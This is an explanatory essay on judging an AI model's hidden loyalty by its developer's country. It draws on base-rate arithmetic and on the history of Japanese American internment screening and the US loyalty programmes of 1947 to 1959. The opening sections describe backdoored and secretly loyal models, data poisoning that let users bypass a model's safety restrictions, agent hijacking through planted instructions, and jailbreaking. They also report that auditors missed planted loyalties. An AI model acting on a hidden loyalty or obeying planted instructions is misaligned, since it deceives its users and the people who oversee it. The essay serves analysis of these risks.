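# Judging an AI system's loyalty by its country of origin, and the record of Cold War security clearances

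## What loyalty screening by proxy means, for people and for AI models

Loyalty screening is an attempt to find out, before giving someone sensitive work, whether they secretly serve somebody else. Screening by proxy relies on facts that are easy to look up, such as where a person's parents were born or which clubs the person joined, instead of what the person has done. The United States government screened its own citizens this way in the 1940s and 1950s. Several governments now do something similar with AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and refuse to use some of them because of the country their developer comes from. Whether a government is justified in judging a model disloyal because of who made it depends partly on what "disloyal" can mean for software, and partly on arithmetic about rare events that applies equally to software and people.

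The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. A hidden loyalty is a trained disposition to serve an actor in this way. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. An openly declared allegiance does not count. If a developer publishes a rule that its model must favour the company's products, for example, customers and regulators can object to the rule.

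In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe hidden loyalties that could range from simple to elaborate. The simplest is a backdoor, where training ties some harmful behaviour to a trigger. For example, a coding model might add subtle security flaws to software for the US government but write sound code for everyone else. The most elaborate form is a model that works for its principal in every situation, without a trigger, and chooses its own methods. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do this but might before long.

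A marker is a fact that a screener treats as a stand-in for disloyalty, such as a person's ancestry or a developer's country. Provenance is broader: it covers a model's developer and owner, the base model the developer started with, and the training data. These can all come from different countries. A behavioural test checks what a person or model does. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which matters for such tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves), run them on their own machines and alter them.

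### Four concerns and what origin has to do with each

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists results on performance, cost, resistance to attack and repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from them that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". None of the listed results came from a test for hidden loyalty. A phrase like Lutnick's often combines at least four concerns, and a developer's country is relevant to each in a different way.

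A model's country of origin is some evidence about who had the opportunity to give it a hidden loyalty, because a developer controls the whole of training and a state that controls the developer has the easiest access to it. But outsiders can tamper with training too. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no access to the Chinese company DeepSeek, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then trained on. This planted a backdoor in its R1 model that let users get past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne also cite work by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters.

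They worry most about American models. They rate states as the likeliest attackers, and in their opening scenario Chinese intelligence poisons an American coding model because American firms and agencies rely on it. The 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of principals worth testing for first at about 25. These include senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, as well as American and allied officials and the heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. A state that wants influence inside US agencies has most reason to target whatever model those agencies use, and if they must buy American, it knows to target American models.

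Origin does predict a good deal about open political bias. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, and repeated each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while no other model refused more than 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu warn that this kind of comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals, although the one Chinese model that predated the rules also refused the least of the four.

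Censorship under a published law is mostly open, and Banerjee and Aarne call systematic bias the least worrying form of tampering because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. Censorship is harder to distinguish from hidden tampering when a model gives a false answer with no sign that anything is missing. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

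A state can also bias a model whose developer it neither owns nor regulates. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large open training dataset for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. American commercial models train on similar web text, and they gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

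Vulnerability to attack is the concern least related to loyalty. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker, who may well have no link to the developer or its government. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model drops its safety refusals. Country of origin might correlate with these security flaws if developers in one country spend less on security, but testers can measure the flaws directly and don't need a proxy.

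The remaining concern is that a developer's own government may pressure it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges any organisation or citizen to support state intelligence work, and lets intelligence agencies demand that support. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, points out that the law does not define intelligence work or expressly allow anyone to refuse. For a company in Beijing, origin is hardly a proxy for this risk, because being subject to the law is itself what worries a foreign buyer. But the risk is not limited to Chinese companies. A bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that Chinese laws may also compel Chinese nationals who work in China for American firms to assist.

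A state's power to compel a developer is not evidence that the state has used it, and how much that power matters depends on how the buyer runs the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the state could demand users' data at any time. If an agency runs an open-weight model on its own isolated machines, the developer receives nothing and cannot change the copy. The state could then have influenced the model only by pressing the developer to shape its parameters before release, which is the same concern as hidden loyalty.

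### How a strong marker can be nearly always wrong

Suppose that some marker really does go with disloyalty. What a screener may conclude from it depends on three quantities. The base rate, *b*, is the share of the screened group that is in fact disloyal. Let *s* be the share of disloyal members who carry the marker, and *f* the share of loyal members who carry it. The predictive value is the share of those flagged who are in fact disloyal, and it follows from Bayes' theorem:

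predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In a hypothetical agency with 100,000 staff, 10 are foreign agents. Eight of them have the marker, and so do 2,000 other people.

| | Agents | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 8 | 2,000 | 2,008 |
| No marker | 2 | 97,990 | 97,992 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Here *s* is 80% and *f* is 2%, so the marker is 40 times as common among agents as among everyone else. But only 8 of the 2,008 people flagged are agents, which is 0.4%. The other 2,000 are false positives, loyal people whom the screen treats as disloyal, and the two agents without the marker are false negatives. The marker raises the chance that a given employee is an agent from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 251, which is still very small because the chance started so low. The agency would need about 2,400 agents on its staff for the same marker to make a flagged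 employee more likely than not to be an agent.

The invented agency's rate of ten spies per 100,000 agents is not unfairly low. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector screening for the US government, counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the history of the FBI, a tenth of the invented agency's rate.

The table does contain an argument for using the marker. Excluding all 2,008 people would remove 80% of the agents, and an agency might reasonably do that if exclusion did almost no harm. It would have to describe the exclusion as a precaution, because it would have no grounds in these numbers for calling any one of those people disloyal. Excluded employees lose a career, whereas excluding a model deprives users of a good or cheap tool and the developer of sales, so precaution is easier to justify for a model.

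A behavioural test is subject to the same formula as the marker. The Council calculated the results of using a polygraph more accurate than it thought any real one could be on a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. If the test is set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If it is set so that only 39 loyal employees fail, 8 spies pass. The same sort of test works far better on criminal suspects, where guilt is more common. In another of the Council's examples, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive if half the examinees are guilty, but a 0.4% chance if 1 in 1,000 is.

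The Council advised agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation and never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors screen for rare diseases in a similar way, but they usually have a better second test, and the Council found none for the polygraph. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react to the polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. Suspicion based on a marker can therefore affect the results of a test of behaviour.

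### Association and ancestry

During the Second World War, the US government confined Japanese Americans because of their ancestry and then questioned them about their loyalty. The Cold War loyalty programme that President Truman ordered for federal employees in March 1947 looked mainly at politics. Grounds for dismissal included "sympathetic association" with any organisation on a list of subversive groups, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* records that past protests or strikes could also start an investigation.

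Ancestry could still count informally. In the late 1940s the Veterans Administration's circular *Employee Loyalty Program* gave staff the Attorney General's list, which named the Central Japanese Association of Southern California and a Japanese martial arts society under "Totalitarian". Probably few people without Japanese family belonged to the first group, so a rule about association could in practice screen people by heritage.

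People choose to join an organisation, so membership may be weak evidence of what they believe, but they do not choose their ancestry. A model does not choose its developer either, but the developer chose the training that produced the model's behaviour, and no grandparent has that kind of control over a grandchild. Country of origin can therefore affect a model's conduct in a way that ancestry cannot affect a person's. That effect depends on particular decisions by a particular company, though, and knowing the country is not enough to know what the company decided.

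### Why nobody can count the mistakes

The government accepted from the start that disloyalty was rare. The preamble to the 1947 order, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835*, describes the loyalty of the "overwhelming majority" of employees as beyond question. Truman called membership of an organisation "simply one piece of evidence" in the *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*. Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, a report on the programme's early progress, shows why nobody can in practice work out how often that evidence misled the screeners.

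Attorney General Tom Clark had declared 2,110,521 employees loyal, and 6,344 others had needed further FBI investigation. Of these, 883 had resigned before a hearing, and another 44 shared a name with a suspect who did not work for the government. Loyalty boards had acted on 1,092 cases and judged 59 people disloyal.

The ratio of 59 to 6,344, just under 1%, can't be taken as the predictive value because the 59 are verdicts, and a verdict could rest on the same associations that had raised the suspicion. Some of the 883 may have been agents who left before they were caught, and others may have been loyal people who could not face a hearing or pay for a lawyer. The two million cleared include any spy the FBI missed. The only firm count of false positives is the 44, because records can confirm a mistake about a name but not one about loyalty.

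There is no independent finding of who was disloyal against which to check the screen's results. The National Research Council found the same gap when it reviewed field studies of the polygraph. Many had no separate way to establish who had lied, and some included cases whose outcome the polygraph itself had influenced, which makes a test look more accurate than it is. Dismissal makes the problem worse, because an employee who has lost the job cannot go on to show twenty years of faithful service. A spy who passes the screen, however, may be discovered later. Screeners therefore learn of some of their false negatives and almost none of their false positives, which pushes them towards severity.

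An agency that bans a model by origin also never sees how the model would have behaved. A model's good record doesn't prove much either if its loyalty depends on a trigger that nobody has tried. But researchers can train a hidden loyalty into a model and see whether auditors find it, a test that no loyalty board could run with people. *AIs with Secret Loyalties* reports that auditors have missed loyalties planted in open-weight models when they could question the models but not look inside them.

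## The loyalty screening of Japanese Americans, 1942 to 1946

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which allowed military commanders to exclude anyone they chose from areas they designated. The Army used it to remove more than 100,000 people from the West Coast because of their Japanese ancestry, and the government held them in ten inland camps. Most were Nisei, American citizens whose parents had come from Japan. The rest were mainly Issei, immigrants whom American law barred from citizenship. For the first year, officials made no general attempt to find out who was loyal.

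Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, held that any attempt to screen Japanese Americans for loyalty would fail. The federal Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which investigated the camps in the early 1980s, set out his reasoning in *Ending the Exclusion*, a chapter of its report *Personal Justice Denied*. DeWitt's command relied on two theories. The first was that ethnicity determined loyalty, so people of Japanese descent would side with Japan in the end. The second was that they were so foreign to American habits of thought that nobody could tell the loyal from the disloyal. The theories contradict each other, because anyone who believes the first already claims to know where these people's loyalty lies. DeWitt nevertheless expressed both in January 1943, when he told the Army's Provost Marshal General that "there isn't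 such a thing as a loyal Japanese" and that no investigation could determine their loyalty.

In its chapter on *Executive Order 9066*, the commission quotes DeWitt's admission in early 1942 that no sabotage had taken place. He called this a "disturbing and confirming indication" that sabotage was coming. That inference can't be right. Loyal people commit no sabotage, so ten weeks without any is at least as likely in a loyal population as in one that hides saboteurs. Those ten weeks should have lowered suspicion a little, or left it unchanged if the saboteurs were assumed to be perfectly disciplined and waiting for an order.

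Lieutenant Commander Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence knew the Japanese American community well. He had worked in Japan, run a network of Nisei informants in southern California and helped break a Japanese spy ring there. In late January 1942, he estimated that about 3% of ethnic Japanese in the United States, or 3,500 people, might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. He urged his superiors to handle the matter "on the basis of the individual" and "not on a racial basis". The Navy chose not to challenge the Army, according to Densho Encyclopedia's *Kenneth Ringle*, and DeWitt refused to meet Ringle and his allies to discuss an alternative to mass removal.

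Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for the White House, had reached similar conclusions before Pearl Harbor. He reported that each naval district on the coast had 250 to 300 suspects under surveillance, and that a pro-Japanese speech at a banquet was enough to put someone on the list. Intelligence officers privately thought only 50 or 60 in each district were really dangerous. By their own estimate, about four-fifths of the suspects were not really dangerous, even though they had been selected individually rather than as an ethnic group. A British intelligence officer added that Japan probably employed many more white agents than Japanese ones, and removing the Japanese would not stop the white agents.

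Ringle made one exception to his rule of judging people as individuals. He rated the Kibei, Nisei whose parents had sent them to Japan for schooling, as the most dangerous group and, according to Densho's catalogue summary of his report, thought officials should regard them as enemy aliens. The legal scholar Eric Muller, in *Inference or Impact?* (2003), accepts that some Kibei may have had divided feelings when Japan and the United States went to war. But their upbringing in Japan also gave them a skill the military badly needed, and they made up a large proportion of the people the Army and Navy recruited from the camps for their Japanese language schools.

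### The questionnaire

By late 1942 John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, wanted to recruit Nisei soldiers and release loyal people from the camps. He believed that loyalty was an individual matter and that the Army had lacked the time to judge it in early 1942. When the War Department planned a review of individual loyalty in January 1943, DeWitt objected that it would be "an admission of an original mistake". His aide Karl Bendetsen likewise reasoned that if officials could judge loyalty, they could have done so while people were still in temporary assembly centres, before the government spent $80 million on the camps. Bendetsen also conceded that the difficulty of determining loyalty was "probably true of white people" as well. The officials who had ordered the removal therefore had a reason to oppose individual assessment regardless of whether it would work.

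The review went ahead over DeWitt's objections. In February 1943 ten teams of soldiers and civilian staff went to the camps with a questionnaire for everyone aged 17 and over. Military intelligence would use the answers of draft-age men to decide whom to induct. The Provost Marshal General's office would check the other forms against FBI and naval intelligence records, and DeWitt's command would investigate further. A Japanese American Joint Board, mostly military intelligence officers, would then recommend whether to release each person. The War Relocation Authority, the civilian agency that ran the camps, made the final decision on release, and the Joint Board decided who could work in war plants.

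Two of the 28 questions caused most of the trouble. In question 27, the Army asked men of draft age whether they would serve in combat wherever ordered, while women and Issei were asked about joining the women's corps or the Army Nurse Corps. In question 28, respondents were asked to swear "unqualified allegiance" to the United States and "forswear any form of allegiance or obedience to the Japanese emperor".

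Loyal people had many reasons to answer no. For the Issei, a yes to question 28 meant renouncing the only nationality that American law let them have. The War Relocation Authority soon reworded the question for them, but the distrust remained. Some Nisei suspected a trick, because forswearing an allegiance implies having held it. Others thought a yes to question 27 might count as volunteering, or feared their families would be split up if parents and children answered differently. The form for women and Issei was titled "Application for Leave Clearance", which worried people who had lost their homes and businesses and had nowhere to go. One witness told the commission that for such families "the issue is survival, not loyalty". Another had answered no to both questions because of "the disgusting and shabby treatment given us".

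Even so, 68,018 of the 77,957 people eligible to register, or 87%, gave an unqualified yes to question 28. About 5,300 said no. The rest qualified their answer, left it blank or did not register. The share who did not give an unqualified yes was higher among Nisei men, at over 20%. Densho Encyclopedia's *Questions 27 and 28* gives a larger figure, about 20,000, for people who used either question to protest.

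DeWitt's command took the results as proof that many were disloyal. Some did want to go to Japan and serve it, but the answers also varied with how officials had treated people. At the Minidoka camp in Idaho, where the director consulted Issei leaders beforehand, residents gave the highest proportion of positive answers. At Tule Lake in California, where officials allowed no discussion from the floor, about 3,000 people refused to register at all. Hawaii, where the government carried out no mass removal, provides a stronger contrast. Nearly 10,000 Nisei there, a third of those of draft age, volunteered for the Army. In the camps, 1,208 volunteered out of the 10,000 men the War Department had counted as eligible. Hawaii differed from the mainland in other ways, but ancestry cannot explain the gap because it was the same in both places.

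### How the boards scored the answers

The other questions concerned education, work, reading habits and familiarity with Japanese and American culture. *American Inquisition* (Muller 2007), the main study of the screening, describes how officials tried to turn the answers into numbers and add them up to a loyalty score. Practising judo or being Buddhist lowered a person's score, while playing little-league baseball or being Christian raised it.

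The questionnaire was supposed to judge each person rather than their ancestry, and in a sense it did, because two Nisei could now get different scores. But the children of Japanese immigrants were far more likely than other Americans to practise judo or Buddhism, which they learned mostly from their families. The score therefore largely measured how far someone's upbringing had departed from what officials expected of a Japanese household. A Buddhist who had never done anything for Japan could lose points that a Christian who had once passed on information about shipping movements would keep. The government did not score German or Italian Americans as a group in this way, so only people already singled out by ancestry could lose points for their culture.

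The Joint Board gave up its point system, tried assigning cases to individual members, and then settled on a changing list of factors, any one of which could lead to an adverse recommendation. The factors included being Kibei, holding substantial fixed deposits in Japanese banks, leading an organisation that non-citizens controlled, and refusing to register. None of these was an act of disloyalty. The first three were lawful facts about a person's life before the war, and the fourth was a response to the screening itself.

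DeWitt's command went further in its own research project. Its staff searched four Japanese-language newspapers from 1937 to 1942 for the names of organisations and their members. An organisation could become suspect because it had sent money to Japan for the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905. The staff then marked its members, and sometimes their close relatives, as suspicious. They also counted 29,704 fixed deposits in Japanese banks and found that 40% of adult Nisei had been to Japan.

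Travel to Japan was too common a marker to identify a small number of agents. If Ringle's estimate of 3% held for adult Nisei and all of those potential agents had visited Japan, which is the best case for the marker, 100 people would include 40 travellers, 3 of them potential agents. More than nine in ten of the travellers would still be harmless. The command stopped the project unfinished after two and a half years for lack of staff, and the commission found no sign that it had uncovered any espionage or sabotage.

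DeWitt pointed out that nobody had decided what the Joint Board should conclude about a person on whom it had no information. If the Board presumed loyalty, he argued, it would contradict the reason for the removal, and if it presumed disloyalty, it could clear hardly anyone, because most Nisei were too young to have any record. The commission thought the problem was worse, because one act can prove disloyalty, but to prove loyalty an investigator would have to examine a person's whole life and find no disloyal act. In practice, the Board used the markers to decide cases when the evidence was insufficient.

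### Different verdicts on the same people

The Joint Board handled nearly 39,000 cases in about a year. It recommended release in more than 25,000 and opposed it in 12,600, roughly a third. The War Relocation Authority disregarded about half of the adverse recommendations and released those people. According to Muller, the agencies' missions differed so starkly that the Joint Board never managed to coordinate them. The Authority wanted to empty its camps, the Provost Marshal General's office was responsible for the security of war industry, and DeWitt's command was defending the coast and justifying its own earlier decision.

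A finding of disloyalty could keep someone in a camp, bar them from war work or send them to Tule Lake. The Authority turned Tule Lake into a segregation centre in 1943, with a double fence and six tanks. It announced that it would segregate people who had shown disloyalty "by their acts". Of the 18,422 people there between September 1943 and May 1944, 39% had asked to go to Japan and 26% had given unsatisfactory answers to the questionnaire. Another 31% were there because the Authority had segregated a relative. Some people already at Tule Lake had declared themselves disloyal only to avoid moving again.

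Those who passed the screening could leave for the interior if they had a job and somewhere to live, but they could not return to the West Coast. Muller calls this a form of parole. The War Department had recognised by early 1943 that military necessity could not justify keeping loyal people away from the coast, but Roosevelt did not act to end the exclusion until after the November 1944 election.

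The military then made new judgments about who was too dangerous to go home. Three people challenged theirs in court: Masaru Baba, an honourably discharged Army veteran; Ruth Shiramizu, whose late husband had received the Purple Heart; and George Ochikubo, a dentist from Oakland. The government let Baba and Shiramizu return to keep their cases from being heard. Ochikubo's case went to trial. According to Muller, military witnesses lied under oath about the programme. The judge rejected Ochikubo's challenge. The last camp, Tule Lake, closed in March 1946.

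### What the investigators found afterwards

The commission reported that the government had conceded "at every point" that, when Roosevelt signed the order, it had no evidence of actual sabotage, espionage or fifth-column activity by people of Japanese descent on the West Coast. Congress stated in 1948 that the record of the war contained "not one act of sabotage or espionage" by the people the Army removed. McCloy and Bendetsen testified to the commission that actual incidents had played no part in the decision.

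The most useful evidence on the screening comes from the 6,000 or more people whom the War Relocation Authority released against the Joint Board's advice. Their release allowed a check, rare in loyalty screening, on the Board's judgment, and *Personal Justice Denied* records no espionage or sabotage among them. The test is imperfect because the Authority probably released the less worrying half, and people living inland under restrictions had few secrets to steal. Even so, the result gives very little reason to trust the Board's method of identifying dangerous people.

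Muller separates two inferences behind the camps: that Japanese ancestry made a person's loyalty doubtful, and that people of doubtful loyalty would spy or commit sabotage. He argues that the first may have had some basis for a few of the Kibei and Issei, but that the second had no basis on anything like the scale the government assumed. A government that bans an AI model because of its developer's country likewise needs separate evidence that the model has a hidden loyalty to that country and that this loyalty would lead to harmful acts.

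Muller thinks the size of the burden, more than either inference, made the camps an outrage. If the government had only asked some extra security questions of Japanese Americans who wanted to enter a military base or buy explosives, he thinks people would now see a mistake and not a tragedy. He expects that wartime boards would still have condemned too many people if the Army had judged everyone individually and sent only those who failed to the camps. He also doubts that governments can keep such measures small, since in 1942 a curfew became indefinite confinement within about six months.

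In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld Gordon Hirabayashi's conviction for breaking the curfew, and in 1944 it upheld Fred Korematsu's for defying the exclusion order. It did so partly because it accepted the Army's claim that there had not been enough time to separate the loyal from the disloyal. In the early 1980s the historian Peter Irons and the commission researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found documents that undermined that claim. In the first version of his final report on the removal, DeWitt had written that the separation was impossible no matter how much time the Army had. The War Department had the passage changed, and the Army destroyed copies of the original. *Ending the Exclusion* includes the transcript of a 1943 telephone call in which Bendetsen reminded a colleague that the original ground was "Not that there wasn't time, but that you just couldn't".

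Government lawyers had also known of Ringle's report. One of them, Edward Ennis, warned the Solicitor General before the *Hirabayashi* argument that failing to tell the Court about it "might approximate the suppression of evidence", but the Court did not hear of it. A federal judge vacated Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and an appeals court cleared Hirabayashi in 1987. These rulings could not overturn the Supreme Court's decisions, but by Muller's count, eight of the nine sitting justices had called *Korematsu* a mistake by 2003.

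## The United States loyalty and security programmes, 1947 to 1959

In March 1947, a year after the last of the camps closed, President Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of everyone taking a civilian job with the federal government and a check on everyone who already had one. His Executive Order 9835 was aimed mainly at communists and did not mention ancestry. According to the Truman Library, Truman hesitated at first because he feared for employees' civil liberties. But tension with the Soviet Union was growing, and the Republicans had won control of Congress in November 1946.

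Earlier searches had turned up very little. In the early 1940s Congressman Martin Dies, who chaired the House Committee on Un-American Activities, gave the Attorney General a list of 1,121 people he called disloyal. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) records that only two of them lost their jobs. Congress saw this as a whitewash, but the same result would be expected if nearly everyone on the list was loyal.

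### How Truman's programme worked

Screening began with a search of records. Agencies sent the names of existing staff to the FBI, which checked them against its files. For new recruits, officials also searched the files of military intelligence, local police and the House Un-American Activities Committee, and wrote to schools, former employers and referees. If the records contained anything unfavourable about a recruit's loyalty, investigators carried out a full field investigation, interviewing people who had known the recruit.

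*Security Requirements for Government Employment* (Lay, 1954) includes a report to the National Security Council in which the Civil Service Commission put the cost of a clean records check at about $5 and of a full investigation at about $230. At that rate, fully investigating two million employees would have cost $460 million. The government could afford full investigations only for people whom the records check had flagged.

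The original records check could find only information already on file, and it left out the Commission's own investigative records. The Commission searched those records for two samples of 10,000 existing employees each. It found 40 people in all whom it thought the FBI should investigate, and estimated that searching for everyone else would produce about 3,500 more. An unfavourable file doesn't mean that someone is disloyal, but the samples suggest that the check was incomplete even as a search for unfavourable files.

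Suspects went before a loyalty board of at least three people from their own agency. Eventually there were about 150 of these boards. An employee received written charges, could bring a lawyer and witnesses, and could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board, whose recommendations were advisory. The charges only had to be as specific as the agency thought security allowed. The FBI could also keep an informant's name secret, provided it told the agency enough to judge the information. Rackow found that board members often did not know who had made the original complaint.

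The order, which the Truman Library reproduces, listed six kinds of evidence that a board could consider. Five mainly concerned what a person had done or advocated: sabotage or espionage, treason, promoting violent revolution, leaking documents, and serving another government's interests. The sixth was association with an organisation on the Attorney General's list. The Attorney General added organisations without warning or a hearing. In theory membership did not prove disloyalty, but Rackow concludes that guilt by association emerged in practice. Searching files made this likely, because joining a club or signing a petition usually leaves a record, while spies try to leave no record of their spying.

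### From disloyalty to security risk

At first a board needed "reasonable grounds" for believing that someone was disloyal. Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, lowered the requirement to "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. The same doubt that would acquit a defendant in a criminal trial was now enough to dismiss an employee. Kutler (1986), in *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450*, argues that the change effectively shifted the burden of proof to the accused.

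The State Department had cleared John Service, a career diplomat, in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. The Loyalty Review Board then reopened his case under the new standard and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson dismissed him. Because disloyalty was rare, most of the extra people who failed under this lower threshold were probably loyal.

*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) replaced the loyalty test with a broader one, under which employing someone had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Investigators were still to look for communist associations, but also for heavy drinking, drug addiction, dishonesty, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" (the official term for homosexuality) and anything that might expose a person to pressure. Every agency head could suspend a suspect immediately, and the Loyalty Review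 Board closed. Agencies also had to re-examine people already fully investigated under Truman. The Justice Department supplied a list of 17,816 people whom the FBI had investigated.

The argument for the change was sensible. Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, told Congress in 1950 that a careless employee could do as much damage as a disloyal one. Officials also hesitated to use the loyalty programme because dismissal under it branded someone a traitor. Under a security test, an agency could move a talkative or indebted employee away from secrets without making that accusation.

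But Kimball's own example shows how broadly officials could apply the idea. The Navy had cleared a man of disloyalty, and Kimball said it "could find nothing disloyal about him," but his wife's relatives were Communists and he spent time with them. The Navy offered him a post in another part of the country, and Kimball wanted the power to dismiss him if he refused.

The case for excluding gay employees was that foreign agents could blackmail them. A Senate committee studied the question in 1950, and its main example was an Austrian intelligence officer from before the First World War. The argument was also partly circular, because one reason gay employees feared exposure was that the government would dismiss them. During the first seven months of Eisenhower's programme, 117 people left the State Department with unfavourable information in their files. The information concerned homosexuality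 in 49 cases and subversion in 43, according to the Commission's figures in Lay.

The Commission was unsure how widely the order applied, and asked the Attorney General whether a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital or an animal attendant at the National Zoo could be a security risk. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited the summary procedure to jobs that affected national security, one of several rulings that changed how the programmes worked.

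### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the programmes differ widely because they count different things.

| What the figures cover | Dismissed or refused a job | Resigned or withdrew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's programme, 1947 to 1953 | 560 | 6,828 | Lay |
| Eisenhower's programme, May to December 1953 | 1,086 | 1,400 | Lay |
| Eisenhower's programme, May 1953 to June 1954 | 6,926 together with resignations | included at left | Rackow |
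| Both programmes, 1947 to 1956 (estimate) | 2,700 | 12,000 | Truman Library |

The 560 people whom the government removed or refused to hire on loyalty grounds were about 2% of the 26,236 whose investigation reports went to loyalty boards. The boards had either cleared another 18,279 or not yet decided their cases, and the Army handled 569 under separate laws. Some histories give just over 300 dismissals under Truman. That figure appears to count only formal dismissals, either up to a date before the programme ended or excluding rejected applicants.

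The estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations up to 1956 covers more than five million workers under Truman's and Eisenhower's programmes. It may be too low, because Truman's final figures and those for Eisenhower's first 13 months add up to 14,314 departures by the middle of 1954, already close to the estimate's total of 14,700. However, many of Eisenhower's cases had little to do with security.

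These counts cover only the federal civil service. By 1956 other programmes covered nearly three million employees of defence contractors and about 800,000 seamen and dockworkers.

Eisenhower's officials added to the confusion between security risks and Communists. In October 1953 the White House announced 1,456 departures from government jobs. Attorney General Herbert Brownell called these people security risks and, in the same statement, promised an end to Communist infiltration. Eisenhower told Congress in January 1954 that the number had passed 2,200. Reporters asked for months how many were Communists.

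The Commission eventually sorted the 2,486 departures up to the end of 1953 into overlapping categories. Only 429 people, or 17%, had files containing information about subversion. (The report's main text has 492, apparently a slip.) The category for criminal convictions included 636 people. Rackow's higher total of 2,727 seems to come from adding the categories together. Only 33 of the 1,086 people whom agencies dismissed had received a hearing.

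Philip Young, the Commission's chairman, could not tell senators how many of the 429 had resigned or whether any of them was a Communist. Defence officials later testified that a substantial number of their supposed security cases were ordinary dismissals for unsuitability. The Air Force's chief security officer told reporters he would bet that such dismissals made up as much as 95% of the cases in his service.

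### The engineers at Fort Monmouth

Fort Monmouth, an Army Signal Corps base in New Jersey that developed radar, had a history of espionage. Julius Rosenberg, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant all worked for the Signal Corps. During the Second World War they passed the Soviet Union thousands of pages on military technology, most of them from defence contractors, according to Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth*.

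In February 1945 the Signal Corps dismissed Rosenberg for past communist activities. Using that marker, it had removed an actual spy without knowing he was one. Monmouth Timeline's *1945 Marks the End of the Soviet Spy Ring at Fort Monmouth* reports that he had a job with a defence contractor within two weeks. He went on passing secrets. All three men had left the Signal Corps by 1946.

The FBI arrested Julius Rosenberg in July 1950. Moment Magazine's *The Other Rosenbergs* (2011) describes how, two months later, the Air Force suspended two engineers named Milton Rosenberg and Sidney Rosenberg within an hour of each other at a laboratory near Fort Monmouth. Neither was related to Julius or had met him. They were accused of associating with a former neighbour, Louis Kaplan, whom officials suspected of communism. Both said they barely knew Kaplan, though their wives had sometimes bought eggs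 from his wife.

The evidence came from a maintenance man who had told the FBI that he saw Kaplan in Sidney's kitchen. According to the charges, Milton had been there too. At Milton's hearing the witness withdrew the statement about seeing them together. At Sidney's hearing he insisted that he had seen Kaplan. Sidney replied that the visitor was a fellow student who looked like Kaplan and was helping with mathematics. The board cleared Milton after six months and Sidney after nine.

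After Eisenhower's order, the FBI investigated both men again on the same charges, and they were cleared a second time. Milton's file records that some informants had assumed all the Jews in the housing project were friendly with one another, and that Milton knew Kaplan because they shared a religion. Being Jewish thus served as evidence of association, which was a ground for suspicion, although neither president's order made being Jewish a ground in itself.

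In the autumn of 1953, while Senator Joseph McCarthy was investigating Fort Monmouth, Army security officers suspended 42 employees there. Many of them had studied engineering at the City College of New York in the same classes as Julius Rosenberg, according to a history of McCarthy's hearings by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2003). Other grounds for suspension included attending a benefit for Russian children and belonging to a suspect union branch.

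Monmouth Timeline counts 39 Jews among the 42, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report* counts 38. The agency's *Anti-Defamation League Criticized for Action in Security Case* gives 45 suspensions and says 41 of those employees were believed to be Jewish. The share is at least nine in ten by all three counts.

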